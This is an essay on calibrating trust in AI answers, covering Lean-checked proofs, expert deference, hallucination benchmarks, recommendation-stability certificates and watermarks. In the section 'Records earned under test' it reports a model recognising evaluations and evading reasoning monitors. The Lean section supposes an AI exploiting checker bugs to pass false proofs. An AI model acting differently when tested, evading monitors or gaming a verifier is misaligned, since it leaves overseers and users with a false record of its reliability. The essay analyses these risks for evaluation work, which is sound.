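Suppose a reader accepts 80% of the sound arguments she meets and 60% of the unsound ones and, for simplicity, that true claims come with sound arguments and false claims with unsound ones. When she accepts an argument, the likelihood ratio is 80/60, or 1.33, which raises her confidence in a claim from 50% to only 57%. The source in the earlier example, with its ratio of 19, would raise it from 50% to 95% without giving any argument. She would need to accept more than ten arguments to match that, even if her judgments of them were independent, and they hardly would be, because she would bring the same blind spots to each.

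A reader who rejects 20% of sound arguments and 40% of unsound ones learns more from rejecting an argument than from accepting one. A rejection halves the odds, so a claim that started at 50% falls to 33%. These rejection rates are made up, and only experiments can show how well people judge AI text, but any reader who accepts sound and unsound arguments at similar rates is in much the same position.

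In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander (2013) describes being unable to tell good arguments from bad ones about ancient history. When he was young, he read *Ages in Chaos*, Immanuel Velikovsky's rewriting of ancient history, and thought it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, which did too. He broke out of this cycle by reading other cranks, who all seemed to have proved their theories even though the theories contradicted each other. Noah's Flood, for example, could not be a memory both of the fall of Atlantis and of a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and should accept what professors of archaeology believe, however good the next argument sounds. The essay's title borrows a psychological term for giving up after repeated failure, but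 Alexander says this is also the correct Bayesian response. If false arguments convince him as easily as true ones, being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it isn't evidence either way, and he should keep the belief he started with.

Some of his readers thought this too gloomy. One commented that an outsider can still check the arithmetic, notice whether a study had 15 subjects or 15,000, and be wary of a theory that needs five assumptions. Another advised testing ideas against reality. Alexander replied that this is usually the hard part, because studies conflict and somebody has to decide which to believe. He still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, and he admits that only people without this kind of helplessness can discover that an accepted belief is wrong.

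A chatbot makes it easy for a reader to test her own gullibility the way he discovered his. She can ask it to argue first for a claim and then against it. (Some AI safety researchers go further and have two systems debate in front of a judge.) If both arguments convince her, her being convinced is very weak evidence that a claim on that subject is true, and she should rely on the source's record instead.

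### Missing evidence and borrowed premises

Even a reader who judges arguments perfectly can go wrong if the speaker chose what to show her. Suppose a chatbot cites a trial in which a drug worked. A useless drug has a 5% chance of doing well in a trial, and an effective one has an 80% chance. If the chatbot would have cited the trial whatever the result, a favourable result is 16 times as likely if the drug is effective as if it is useless. But if the chatbot picked a favourable trial out of 20, that ratio drops to about 1.6, because even a useless drug has a 64% chance of at least one favourable result, and an effective drug is almost certain to have one. The trial report is identical in both cases, so the reader cannot tell them apart by studying it harder. She has to know how the speaker chose it, which is a fact about provenance. Chris Hallquist made a similar point in a comment on Alexander's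 essay. Anyone who believes one person's argument without looking further is trusting that person not to have left anything out.

Most arguments also rest on premises that the reader cannot check. A chatbot might tell the woman with the headache that warfarin slows clotting, that ibuprofen interferes with platelets and irritates the stomach lining, and that taking them together therefore makes bleeding more likely. She can see that the conclusion follows, but she has to take the premises on somebody's word, just as she would have taken the conclusion. If an argument needs four independent premises and each is 95% likely to be true, all four hold only about 81% of the time. An explanation still helps her because she can compare each premise with a textbook, although she is then trusting the textbook.

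### Proofs that a computer can check

Formal proofs in mathematics avoid all of these problems. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, restates the definition of proof that David Hilbert gave about a century ago. A formal proof is a list of statements in a precise symbolic language. Each statement must either be an axiom or follow from two earlier ones, as B follows from "A" and "if A, then B". The last statement is the theorem. Nobody needs to understand what the statements are about to check them, so a computer can do it. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, adds that a computer usually has to do it, because there are so many steps.

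The checker behind the big results of 2026 is a program called Lean. Leonardo de Moura created it at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code was correct, according to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Authors write a theorem and its proof in Lean's language, and a core program called the *kernel* checks that every step obeys the rules and that the proof ends in the stated theorem. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman's *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) shows the start of a Lean proof that no fraction multiplied by itself gives 2, with a red line marking a step that Lean rejected.

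A proof checker's kernel applies the same rules whether the proof comes from a genius, a liar or a machine that tries steps at random. A reader who would accept 60% of unsound arguments can leave the judging to a program that accepts almost none. Omitted counterevidence cannot mislead her, because a valid proof from true axioms rules out any counterevidence. She also does not depend on a stranger's reports, since the only premises are the axioms and definitions, which she can inspect. If a checker passed every valid proof and one invalid proof in 10,000, a pass would raise a claim's probability from 1% to about 99%.

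In September 2026, being able to check a proof let mathematicians believe a result they would otherwise have had good reason to doubt. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is whether they can "blow up", meaning that a quantity such as the fluid's speed becomes infinite. OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had found a blow-up in about 88 hours, at a cost that Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* puts at $15 million for a paying customer. OpenAI had a product to sell, and nobody outside the company had seen its system at work. But it published the proof in Lean, and as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out, anyone can run the check, so nobody has to take the company's word for the mathematics.

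A month later OpenAI released 722 more papers, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximation methods is NP-hard, which means roughly that no fast algorithm is likely to do it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the first impressions of his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years. She thought the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. Many of its citations were irrelevant, and it centred on a bizarre new construction that she called "alien craziness". An experienced referee who saw these signs in an unknown author's paper would probably stop reading. Yet the proof came with Lean code that passes the check, so the conjecture is true. Most readers can judge an argument only by the usual signs of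 quality, and in this case those signs were misleading.

The proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers, came with hardly any argument that people could read. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, lists it last among three results of November 2026, ordered by how far people had digested them. The first, a blow-up proof for the simpler Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, came with a readable paper. The second, a blow-up proof for the Navier–Stokes equations, came with a paper that people could follow but that still needed proper writing up. The Riemann hypothesis proof, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge had obtained from an internal AI model, existed only in Lean. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*,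 puts its length at 17.4 million lines and expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

### What a person still has to check

Lean establishes the formal statement, but a person has to confirm that this statement matches the headline claim. Bill Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), worries much more about a mismatch than about bugs in the program. Such a mistake is easy to make. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and an author who forgets this can prove a valid theorem that isn't the one she meant. The reader also has to check that the file contains no added axioms and no use of the command "sorry", which lets an author leave a gap in a proof. These checks take far less time than reading the proof, but they require someone who knows both Lean and the subject.

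The Navier–Stokes result shows how a headline can mislead readers about what a theorem proves. In OpenAI's theorem, a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official problem allows such a force under statements C and D, and Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description, told Quanta that he was thrilled to see the problem solved. But a newspaper reader who concluded that a fluid can blow up without an outside force believed something that nobody had yet proved. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, proved it in November.

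Lean also checks only the proof in the file, which may differ from the one in the accompanying paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof relies on a wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they ask for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot uses the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepts this version because the theorem is true and the new proof is valid, but the written proof is still wrong.

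Bastounis and colleagues find similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five. Another has a different bound and a different proof in Lean. They do not say that the paper is mistaken, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. They conclude that the written argument needs the same scrutiny as any other. A mathematician can accept the blow-up result now, but should check a lemma from the paper before building on it.

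Many of OpenAI's results lack even this support. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, reports that only about 45% of the 722 papers came with any Lean code. It adds that AI-written code needs certain tests before anyone relies on it, and that in November nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's release. For the papers without Lean code, readers must still judge the prose arguments and their source. The source gives them little basis for trust because OpenAI named no individual authors, so no mathematician answers for any particular paper.

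OpenAI has retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error. Aaronson notes that no AI result with Lean code has needed retracting so far, while several without it have. This record is encouraging, but it is a weaker reason to trust Lean than the way Lean works. Three retractions among roughly 400 papers is a rate of less than 1%. At that rate, we would expect two or three retractions among the 325 or so papers with Lean code, and the chance of seeing none would be about one in twelve.

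Lean itself can have faults. Past bugs in its kernel allowed proofs that 0 = 1, from which anything follows, and Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit a remaining weakness to prove something false. He sees no sign that this has happened. Still, an AI system rewarded for passing the check might search for such a weakness, which a human mathematician would be unlikely to do. Running important proofs through a second checker written by different programmers would make exploiting a bug much harder.

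Friedman objects that believing a theorem because Lean has verified it is "basically an appeal to authority", since he does not know the result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. He is right that people who have not read the proof rely on Lean and on those who built it. But they rely on the same program for every theorem, and anybody can examine that program or repeat its checks. The provenance of the checker still matters, but they do not have to form a separate opinion of OpenAI, Alpöge and every stranger who claims a proof.

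Other critics think that mechanical checking leaves out what matters most about proof. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, repeat an argument they first made with Alan Perlis in 1979, that people come to believe a theorem only after reading it, criticising it and absorbing it into their work. They call OpenAI's release industrial pollution, because 722 unreadable papers compete for limited human attention. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a real proof must be something people can share and learn from. Both papers make a fair complaint about understanding, but it is a much weaker objection to believing the result. Mathematicians needed the social process partly because it was their best way to catch mistakes, and a kernel catches mistakes in logic more reliably than a tired referee. Whether or not the 17.4 million lines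 count as a proof, they are an excellent reason to think that the Riemann hypothesis is true.

Formal checking used to take teams of volunteers. OpenAI's agents needed 17 hours for Navier–Stokes, and Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that the cost has fallen by four orders of magnitude. He suggests also using it outside mathematics, for instance to prove that a company's security policies don't contradict each other or that a self-executing contract caps someone's losses. Such proofs rest on assumptions about the world that Lean cannot check. It could confirm that a bleeding risk follows from certain statements about warfarin and ibuprofen, but somebody would still have to find out from patients whether those statements are true.

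### Who gets the credit

The argument over Navier–Stokes moved quickly from whether the theorem was true to who deserved credit for it. Buckmaster and Alpöge, who works for OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had been working on the problem using smooth external forces, an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had introduced and few others were following. Live Science reports that OpenAI began its own effort on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved a Millennium problem. Buckmaster had also been putting his drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and asked whether the company's model had trained on them. OpenAI denied that its staff or agents had seen the pair's work before its release, but said at the time that it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Buckmaster said that he was not accusing anyone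 and called for an independent investigation.

None of this affects the theorem. Even if OpenAI's agents had copied every idea from somebody else, the Lean file would pass the same check. The history matters a great deal for prizes and careers, and mathematicians have begun to use Lean to claim credit too. Fortnow observes in Computational Complexity that a verified file now works as a time-stamp that lets authors claim a theorem before they have written it up properly.

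The proof's history also matters for judging what AI can do. The proof is strong evidence of the agents' ability if they worked it out from the problem statement, but weaker evidence if they started from other people's unpublished ideas. Checking the proof can't settle which happened, so readers have only the two sides' statements, at least until someone independent examines OpenAI's records.

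## The case for calibrated deference

Few of the questions people ask chatbots have answers a computer can prove, and the woman who takes warfarin may be unable to judge her chatbot's explanation. But she, or somebody acting for her, can find out how often the chatbot has been right about drug interactions. *Calibrated deference* means believing a source as much as its record on that kind of question warrants. People already do this with weather forecasts: hardly anyone could follow the physics behind them, but most people have learned to trust tomorrow's forecast more than next week's.

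### Reliability as a reason to believe

The philosophical basis for calibrated deference is *reliabilism*, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. It holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Eyesight in good light is such a process, unlike wishful thinking, and a person can rely on her eyes without knowing how they work. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to AI in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*. They argue that a system can give justified outputs without intentions or an understanding of truth, provided it reliably tracks the truth. They work at Google, which sells such systems, but they ask that a system's competence be demonstrable.

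That extra demand matters because of a well-known objection to simple reliabilism. In 1980 the philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, who has a reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. His clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. Simple reliabilism implies that this belief is justified, yet from Norman's own point of view it is a hunch. A person who believes a chatbot without knowing its record is in much the same position, even if the record is excellent. Calibrated deference therefore requires the reader to have some evidence that the source is reliable, which brings it close to Fricker's demand for evidence of a speaker's competence.

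### Goldman's signs of expertise

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice could get such evidence. His novice hears two supposed experts contradict each other and knows too little to settle the matter herself. Goldman lists five things she might consider:

- the arguments that each expert gives for her own view and against her rival's
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what other experts think of their competence, including their qualifications
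- their interests and biases
- their track records

A novice usually can't judge the premises of the experts' arguments, but she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other never manages to. Goldman counts this as an indirect sign of expertise. He warns that quick, smooth answers are a much weaker sign, because a well-coached witness can give them too. Chatbots are fluent on nearly every subject, so a novice can infer almost nothing from their fluency.

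As with the pasted chatbot answers discussed earlier, agreement counts only if the sources are at least partly independent, but Goldman shows that copying is not the only problem. Suppose a second expert endorses 80% of the first expert's true claims and 80% of her false ones. His agreement has a likelihood ratio of 80/80, or 1, so it adds no evidence, even though he often dissents. If he endorsed 90% of her true claims and only 30% of her false ones, the ratio would be 3. Asking a second chatbot therefore helps only to the extent that it would catch the first one's mistakes, and two models trained on much the same web pages may well share those mistakes.

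To show how interests can affect experts' conclusions, Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs. Studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for studies sponsored by drug companies. AI companies have a similar interest in the accuracy figures they publish about their own models, so outside testers' figures deserve more weight.

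Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence, though it seems that a novice who can't judge an expert's answers can't know how many were right. He replies that a question can be too hard for her now and easy later. Hardly anyone alive in 2000 could have said whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. Likewise, someone who can't repair an air conditioner can tell whether it works after the repair. Such questions often have thousands of possible answers, so an expert who keeps getting them right is unlikely to be just lucky. Once the novice has identified a few real experts this way, she can ask them about others, and she can expect the people they trained to be good too.

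Goldman admits that a juror cannot look up the track records of the expert witnesses in front of her. Users of AI are better off, since a tester can put thousands of questions to a model, more than any human expert would agree to answer, and publish the results.

### Replacing or weighing one's own reasons

A reader who has found a source with a better record than her own still has to decide what to do with her own opinion. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski, adapting Joseph Raz's account of political authority, argues that she should set it aside. According to Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018), Zagzebski models this on a driver at a red light. A driver who accepts the law's authority doesn't weigh it against her hurry, which no longer counts as a reason to drive on. Similarly, an expert's word should replace the layperson's own reasons rather than be weighed alongside them.

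Raz's argument for deference is based on track records. Suppose an expert answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a layperson answers 70% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 34 questions in 100, and the expert will be right on 27 of those. The layperson will score 90% if she always follows the expert, but only 80% if she keeps her own view in a randomly chosen half of the disagreements.

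Zagzebski adds an experiment in which rats do better than people. A light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, and the task is to predict the next flash. People tend to guess green about 75% of the time, which makes them right on about 62% of flashes. Rats always choose green and are right on 75%.

Lackey has two good replies. First, someone can follow an expert every time without discarding her own reasons, because the expert's word may outweigh them every time. Second, always following the expert isn't the best policy. Suppose that on two questions in 100 the layperson is certain that the expert has slipped, and that she is right about this nine times out of ten. If she keeps weighing her own reasons and overrules the expert only in those cases, her score rises from 90% to 91.6%.

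Lackey would therefore treat experts as advisers, the way jurors treat expert witnesses, and she expects an adviser to be able to explain her advice. In her example, an oncologist called Matilda tells a patient he has pancreatic cancer. She is right, but she knows this only from a competent colleague and hasn't seen the test results. Lackey thinks Matilda should not make the statement as his doctor, because she couldn't answer his questions about it.

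In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann gives probably the best argument for replacement. An expert has normally already considered any evidence a layperson has. If the layperson adds that evidence to the expert's verdict, she either counts it twice or gives weight to something the expert had good reason to dismiss. Grundmann compares this to seeing widgets that look red and then learning that a red lamp is shining on them. Their red appearance is then no longer evidence of their colour.

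He acknowledges that his argument holds only if the layperson has no reason to think that she has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on something outside his field, or that the evidence allows more than one reasonable answer. People who consult chatbots often don't meet the first condition. The woman with the headache knows that she had a stomach ulcer last year, but the chatbot doesn't have that information unless she mentions it.

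In Bayesian terms, replacement is a special case of weighing, in which a reader's own evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1 once she knows the expert's view. This case is the mirror image of Yudkowsky's argument in the previous section, because a reader who can't assess an argument at all learns nothing from it once she knows what the expert thinks.

### An outrageous answer from a good source

The two policies lead to different conclusions when a source with an excellent record says something absurd. In Zagzebski's example, a physician tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life. Suppose she instead asks her chatbot whether 4,000 ibuprofen tablets an hour would be safe, and it answers yes. The chatbot has been right on 98% of yes-or-no drug questions, and it is equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no.

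Zagzebski says the patient may stop regarding the physician as an authority, because she trusts her belief about the pills more than her judgement of the physician. Lackey objects that this is still weighing reasons, because if all the patient's other reasons were excluded, she would have no grounds for finding the advice absurd.

Grundmann accepts replacement, as Zagzebski does, but agrees that her reply fails. If a layperson's reasons count for nothing, they can't overturn the expert's verdict. They can still make the verdict feel false, just as an optical illusion still looks real to someone who knows about it, but that feeling isn't evidence. He would let a layperson reject an expert's claim only for reasons from outside the expert's field, such as the fact that most other experts disagree or that nobody could physically swallow 40,000 pills in an hour.

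A claim can seem outrageous and be true. If someone adds 12 metres to a rope that fits tightly around the equator and spaces it evenly, the rope will stand 1.9 metres off the ground. Most people would say it would hardly rise at all. A person who trusted her strong sense that 1.9 metres was wrong would reject a correct answer.

Weighing the chatbot's reliability against the plausibility of its claim can deal with both cases. The chatbot's likelihood ratio is 98/2, or 49. If the woman puts the odds of a surprising claim about a drug at 1 to 9, the chatbot's assertion raises the claim's probability to about 84%, and she should believe it. If she puts the odds that 4,000 tablets an hour is safe at 1 to a million, the chatbot's assertion raises them only to about 1 to 20,000, so it is far more likely that she has found one of its mistakes.

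The rope example shows that she must also be careful with her own odds. Most adults have good reason to be nearly certain that taking thousands of tablets an hour would kill them. Few have any record with puzzles about the equator, so they aren't justified in giving one-in-a-million odds against the answer. Where her strong convictions have often been wrong, she should keep her odds moderate, and weighing will then lead to nearly the same beliefs as replacement.

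Weighing also works when sources disagree, which Lackey thinks replacement cannot do. If one chatbot with a ratio of 49 says yes and an independent one with a ratio of 19 says no, a reader who started at even odds should put the probability of yes at about 72%. If each chatbot's answer instead replaced all her other reasons, she would have no way to choose between them.

### How often a model guesses

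To do this calculation for a real system, a reader needs to know how often the system is right *when it gives an answer*. Ordinary test scores don't measure this. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, points out that a test with no penalty for wrong answers encourages models, and the laboratories that train them, to attempt every question. It therefore launched AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics. A model loses marks for a wrong answer but not for declining to answer.

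Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none, when it fails to answer a question correctly. This is in effect a guessing rate, and it varies widely between models. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

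The chance that an answer is right follows from this rate and the share of questions that the model gets right. Suppose a model answers 50 questions in 100 correctly and has a guessing rate of 59%. It fails on the other 50, gives wrong answers to 29.5 of them on average, and mostly declines the rest. So it answers 79.5 questions and is right on 50 of them, or 63%. If *a* is the share answered correctly and *h* is the guessing rate, then

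P(correct | answered) = a / (a + (1 − a)h)

Applying the same assumed *a* of 0.5 to all four models shows how much guessing matters by itself:

| Model | Guessing rate | Chance that an answer is right if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 67% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 96% |

The real values of *a* differ, and for some models the firm's net scores (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) show them. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 implies that it gets about 59% of the questions right and that about 93% of the answers it gives are correct. Claude Opus 5.5's net score of 48 implies about 65% and 79%. Claude Fable 5.1 gets the most questions right of any model, 68%, but its net score of 46 means that it gets 22% wrong, so only about 76% of its answers are correct.

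Carbon's answers therefore deserve more belief than Fable's, even though Fable gives more correct ones. A researcher who will check every answer might still prefer Fable for that reason, but someone who can't check would do better with Carbon.

A low guessing rate is not enough either. In an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis rankings, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. If a model with that rate knew only 2% of the answers, about a third of the answers it gave would still be wrong, because it would give so few right ones.

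All these figures come from deliberately hard questions that test a model's recall. They would be far too pessimistic for everyday questions, and a chatbot that searches the web may do better.

### Wrong answers about voting

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned tests of seven chatbots on practical questions about voting. NPR reported the results that month in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. In October, 14% of the answers were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If every chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged between 7% and 8%.

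A voter who had heard only the overall figure would have trusted Claude too much and ChatGPT slightly too little. The ranking from the recall test would not have helped her, because GPT-6.2 Astra guessed more often than Claude Opus 5.5 on that test. The two tests differ in too many ways for us to conclude much from the reversal, but the drug tests described earlier produced a similar reversal between Gemini and Copilot.

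Two of the companies responded. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The non-profit answered that it got comparable results on the web version. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. Both companies were in effect saying that the published record did not describe the product voters would now be using, and this is a general difficulty for calibrated deference.

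### Which record counts

Philosophers have raised a form of this objection to reliabilism for decades, calling it the *generality problem*. The process that produces a belief can be described in many ways. The woman's answer about ibuprofen came from a chatbot, from this particular chatbot, from this chatbot on a question about drugs, and from this chatbot on a hurried question about blood thinners. The success rate may differ for each description, so she needs a way to decide which one to use.

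Narrower track records are more relevant but contain fewer cases. If a chatbot has answered 19 of 20 questions about warfarin correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to nearly 100%. If it has answered 950 of 1,000 general drug questions correctly, its accuracy on those is fairly certain to be between 93% and 97%, but questions about warfarin may be harder than average. A sensible reader would start from the broad record and give the narrow one more weight as its cases accumulate.

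A broad record can mislead about how well a model does on a particular task. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranks Carbon first overall, but Carbon leads on only four of the nine tests in the index. On a test of office work, it trails several other models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights anyone can download.

Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, offers a more principled way to decide which track records carry over to other tasks. He argues that we should assess the whole *arrangement*, meaning the model together with its instructions, tools, records and human or automatic checkers. Success on one task supports expectations about another if the same means of catching errors operate in both. In his example, a statement that a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead deserves confidence if it comes from a calibrated instrument with a log of its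 checks, but very little if it comes from a model that has merely seen many such reports, even if it happens to be true.

Reynolds predicts that added tools will help only in some cases. Looking up records should help when the model lacks a record, and running code should help when a test can expose the mistake. He hasn't yet shown this by experiment, but it gives users something practical to look for. A voter can ask whether the chatbot opened her county's election page today or answered from memory. The prediction also makes Anthropic's complaint reasonable in principle, because a model without its usual safeguards is a different system. The non-profit's web results are the right kind of reply to that complaint.

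Records also go out of date. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's guessing rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. If both models answered half the questions correctly, that fall would raise the chance that an answer is right from 52% to 66%. In November the rate was back up to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, though part of the rise may be due to Artificial Analysis removing some of the easier questions in October. Goldman's inference from a proven expert to the people she trained is therefore shaky for AI, because a model can behave quite differently from its predecessor.

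The remedy is to test the model again, which takes far less time than retesting a person. Until someone does, users should give the old record less weight and move their expectations partway back towards those they would have of an unfamiliar system. Microsoft's statement is a reason to think the one-in-four figure is out of date, but it doesn't give voters a new one.

### Records earned under test

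Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. The cars emitted far more on the road. If an AI system likewise behaves better whenever it detects a test, its test record is no guide to how it behaves in ordinary use.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report published with the model, gives some reason to worry about this. It reports that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026).

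Suppose a model gives wrong answers 2% of the time when it recognises a test and 10% of the time otherwise, and that it recognises four tests in five. Its measured error rate will be 3.6%, but users will meet a rate of 10%, nearly three times what they expect. Running more tests of the same kind will only measure the misleading figure more precisely.

The danger that a model will act differently when it recognises a test is smaller for factual questions than for tests of conduct. Being tested can't help a model recall a fact it never learned, although the model might take more care or decline to answer more often. A model may also recognise a test without acting differently. Memorising published answers, a simpler form of cheating, seems to be rare on AA-Omniscience, where 86 models scored almost the same on published questions as on secret ones, with an average difference of 0.2 points.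 But a secret question can still look like a test question, so the comparison doesn't show whether models recognise that they are being tested.

The best response is to collect records from real use by sampling answers people received and checking them. Curl's maintainers produced a small record of this sort when they ruled on 34 published reports. A user's spot-tests on matters she already knows also look like ordinary conversation, though the philosopher P.D. Magnus doubts that a chatbot's accuracy on those matters shows much about its accuracy on others. Without such records, it is safer to treat a test score as the best that users can expect.

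### Recommendations with no right answer

Some questions never produce a record. If a student asks whether to buy a laptop or a tablet, no later event will show that the advice was correct. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, proposed a substitute in September, which they call a *reliance certificate*. They borrow from philosophers who think that a belief is better supported if it would hold up in a wider range of similar circumstances. The certificate records how far a model's recommendation survives four tests:

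- **Repetition.** The tester asks the same question ten more times, with the model's usual randomness switched on.
- **Rewording.** The tester swaps the order of the options, asks which is worse instead of which is better, or substitutes a close synonym.
- **Narrower cases.** The tester asks about eight more specific situations, such as a laptop or a tablet for engineering students.
- **Wider or neighbouring cases.** The tester asks about eight situations beyond the original one, such as secondary-school pupils.

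The first test that changes the recommendation determines how much *warrant*, or support, the certificate assigns to it.

| Category | Where the recommendation first changes | What the user should do |
|---|---|---|
| No Warrant | Repetition or rewording | Find out whether there is any basis for relying on it |
| Conditional Warrant | Narrower cases | Work out which narrower case is hers |
| Basic Warrant | Wider or neighbouring cases | Apply it only to the case she asked about |
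| Strong Warrant | Nowhere | Rely on it fairly broadly |

Vardi and Sedoc tried this on seven models with 100 everyday and professional choices. GPT-5.6 Sol's recommendations were rated No Warrant on 25 choices and Strong Warrant on 36, while those of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B were rated No Warrant on 81. They also asked 63 people to choose between the same options, with about 21 answering each question. For six of the seven models, people agreed more on the choices where the model's recommendation had more warrant.

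In a second study, specialists prepared or reviewed 40 questions and decided in advance which category each belonged in. The six models matched the intended category on 30% to 60% of the questions, which is better than chance but far from precise. More encouragingly, when the specialists had a preferred option, every model recommendation that earned more than No Warrant was for that option.

The certificate also shows whether a model's answer is stable, which the model's stated confidence can miss. Two models said they were 100% confident about whether a musician should sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, then changed their answers when the question was repeated and reworded. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 45% confident about whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, but its choice stayed the same in every test. Asking a model to explain its choice is not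 a safe alternative, because the explanation may not reflect what produced the answer.

Vardi and Sedoc accept that using a limited number of test questions can make a recommendation look better supported than it is, because one more question might have changed the recommendation. The evidence for separating Basic from Strong Warrant is also weak, since the wider cases added no statistically significant information about human agreement for any model.

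A more serious problem is that a model can be consistently wrong. A model that has absorbed a common prejudice from its training text may repeat it in every wording and context, and so earn Strong Warrant. Comparing its answers with people's choices would not expose a prejudice that those people share. Failing the tests is therefore a stronger reason to doubt a recommendation than passing them is to believe it, though a failure may only mean that the two options are about equally good.

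A user can run the first two tests in a few minutes by opening new conversations and swapping the options. If the student's chatbot recommends whichever device she mentions first, she can ignore its advice without knowing anything about laptops.

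## What watermarks and signed credentials can show

A system's track record helps a reader only if she knows that the system produced the claim she is reading. The woman who takes warfarin knows this when she asks her own chatbot about ibuprofen. When she finds the same advice on a health forum, she may not know whether a pharmacist, a stranger or a chatbot wrote it. AI companies now add *origin marks* to much of what their systems produce, partly because European law requires it. One kind is the *watermark*, a hidden statistical pattern in text, images or sound that a detector can find. Another is the *content credential*, a cryptographically signed record of how a file was made and edited.

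### A hidden pattern in the choice of words

A language model writes one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which typically has 50,000 or more, and picks one at random according to those probabilities. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, found a way to hide a pattern in these picks. Companies have since moved to subtler methods, but this one is the easiest to follow. Before each new token, the software does three things:

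1. It combines a secret key with the previous token to get a number.
2. It uses that number to sort the vocabulary at random into a green list, which holds a share γ (gamma) of the tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
3. It raises the model's score for every green token by a fixed amount, and the model then picks a token in the usual way.

In one of their tests, the increase made each green token about 7.4 times as likely relative to the red ones. Suppose a model is equally likely to call a drug combination "risky" or "dangerous", and only "risky" is green. The probability of "risky" rises from 50% to 88%. But if the model has just written "Barack" and gives "Obama" a 99.9% probability of coming next, that probability stays at about 99% even when "Obama" is red. The watermark therefore mainly affects choices between words that would serve about equally well. Because the lists change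 with every token, it doesn't noticeably favour any particular word across the text.

Anyone who has the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens, without access to the model. Text from any other writer should contain a share of about γ. If *g* of the *T* tokens are green, the detector computes

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

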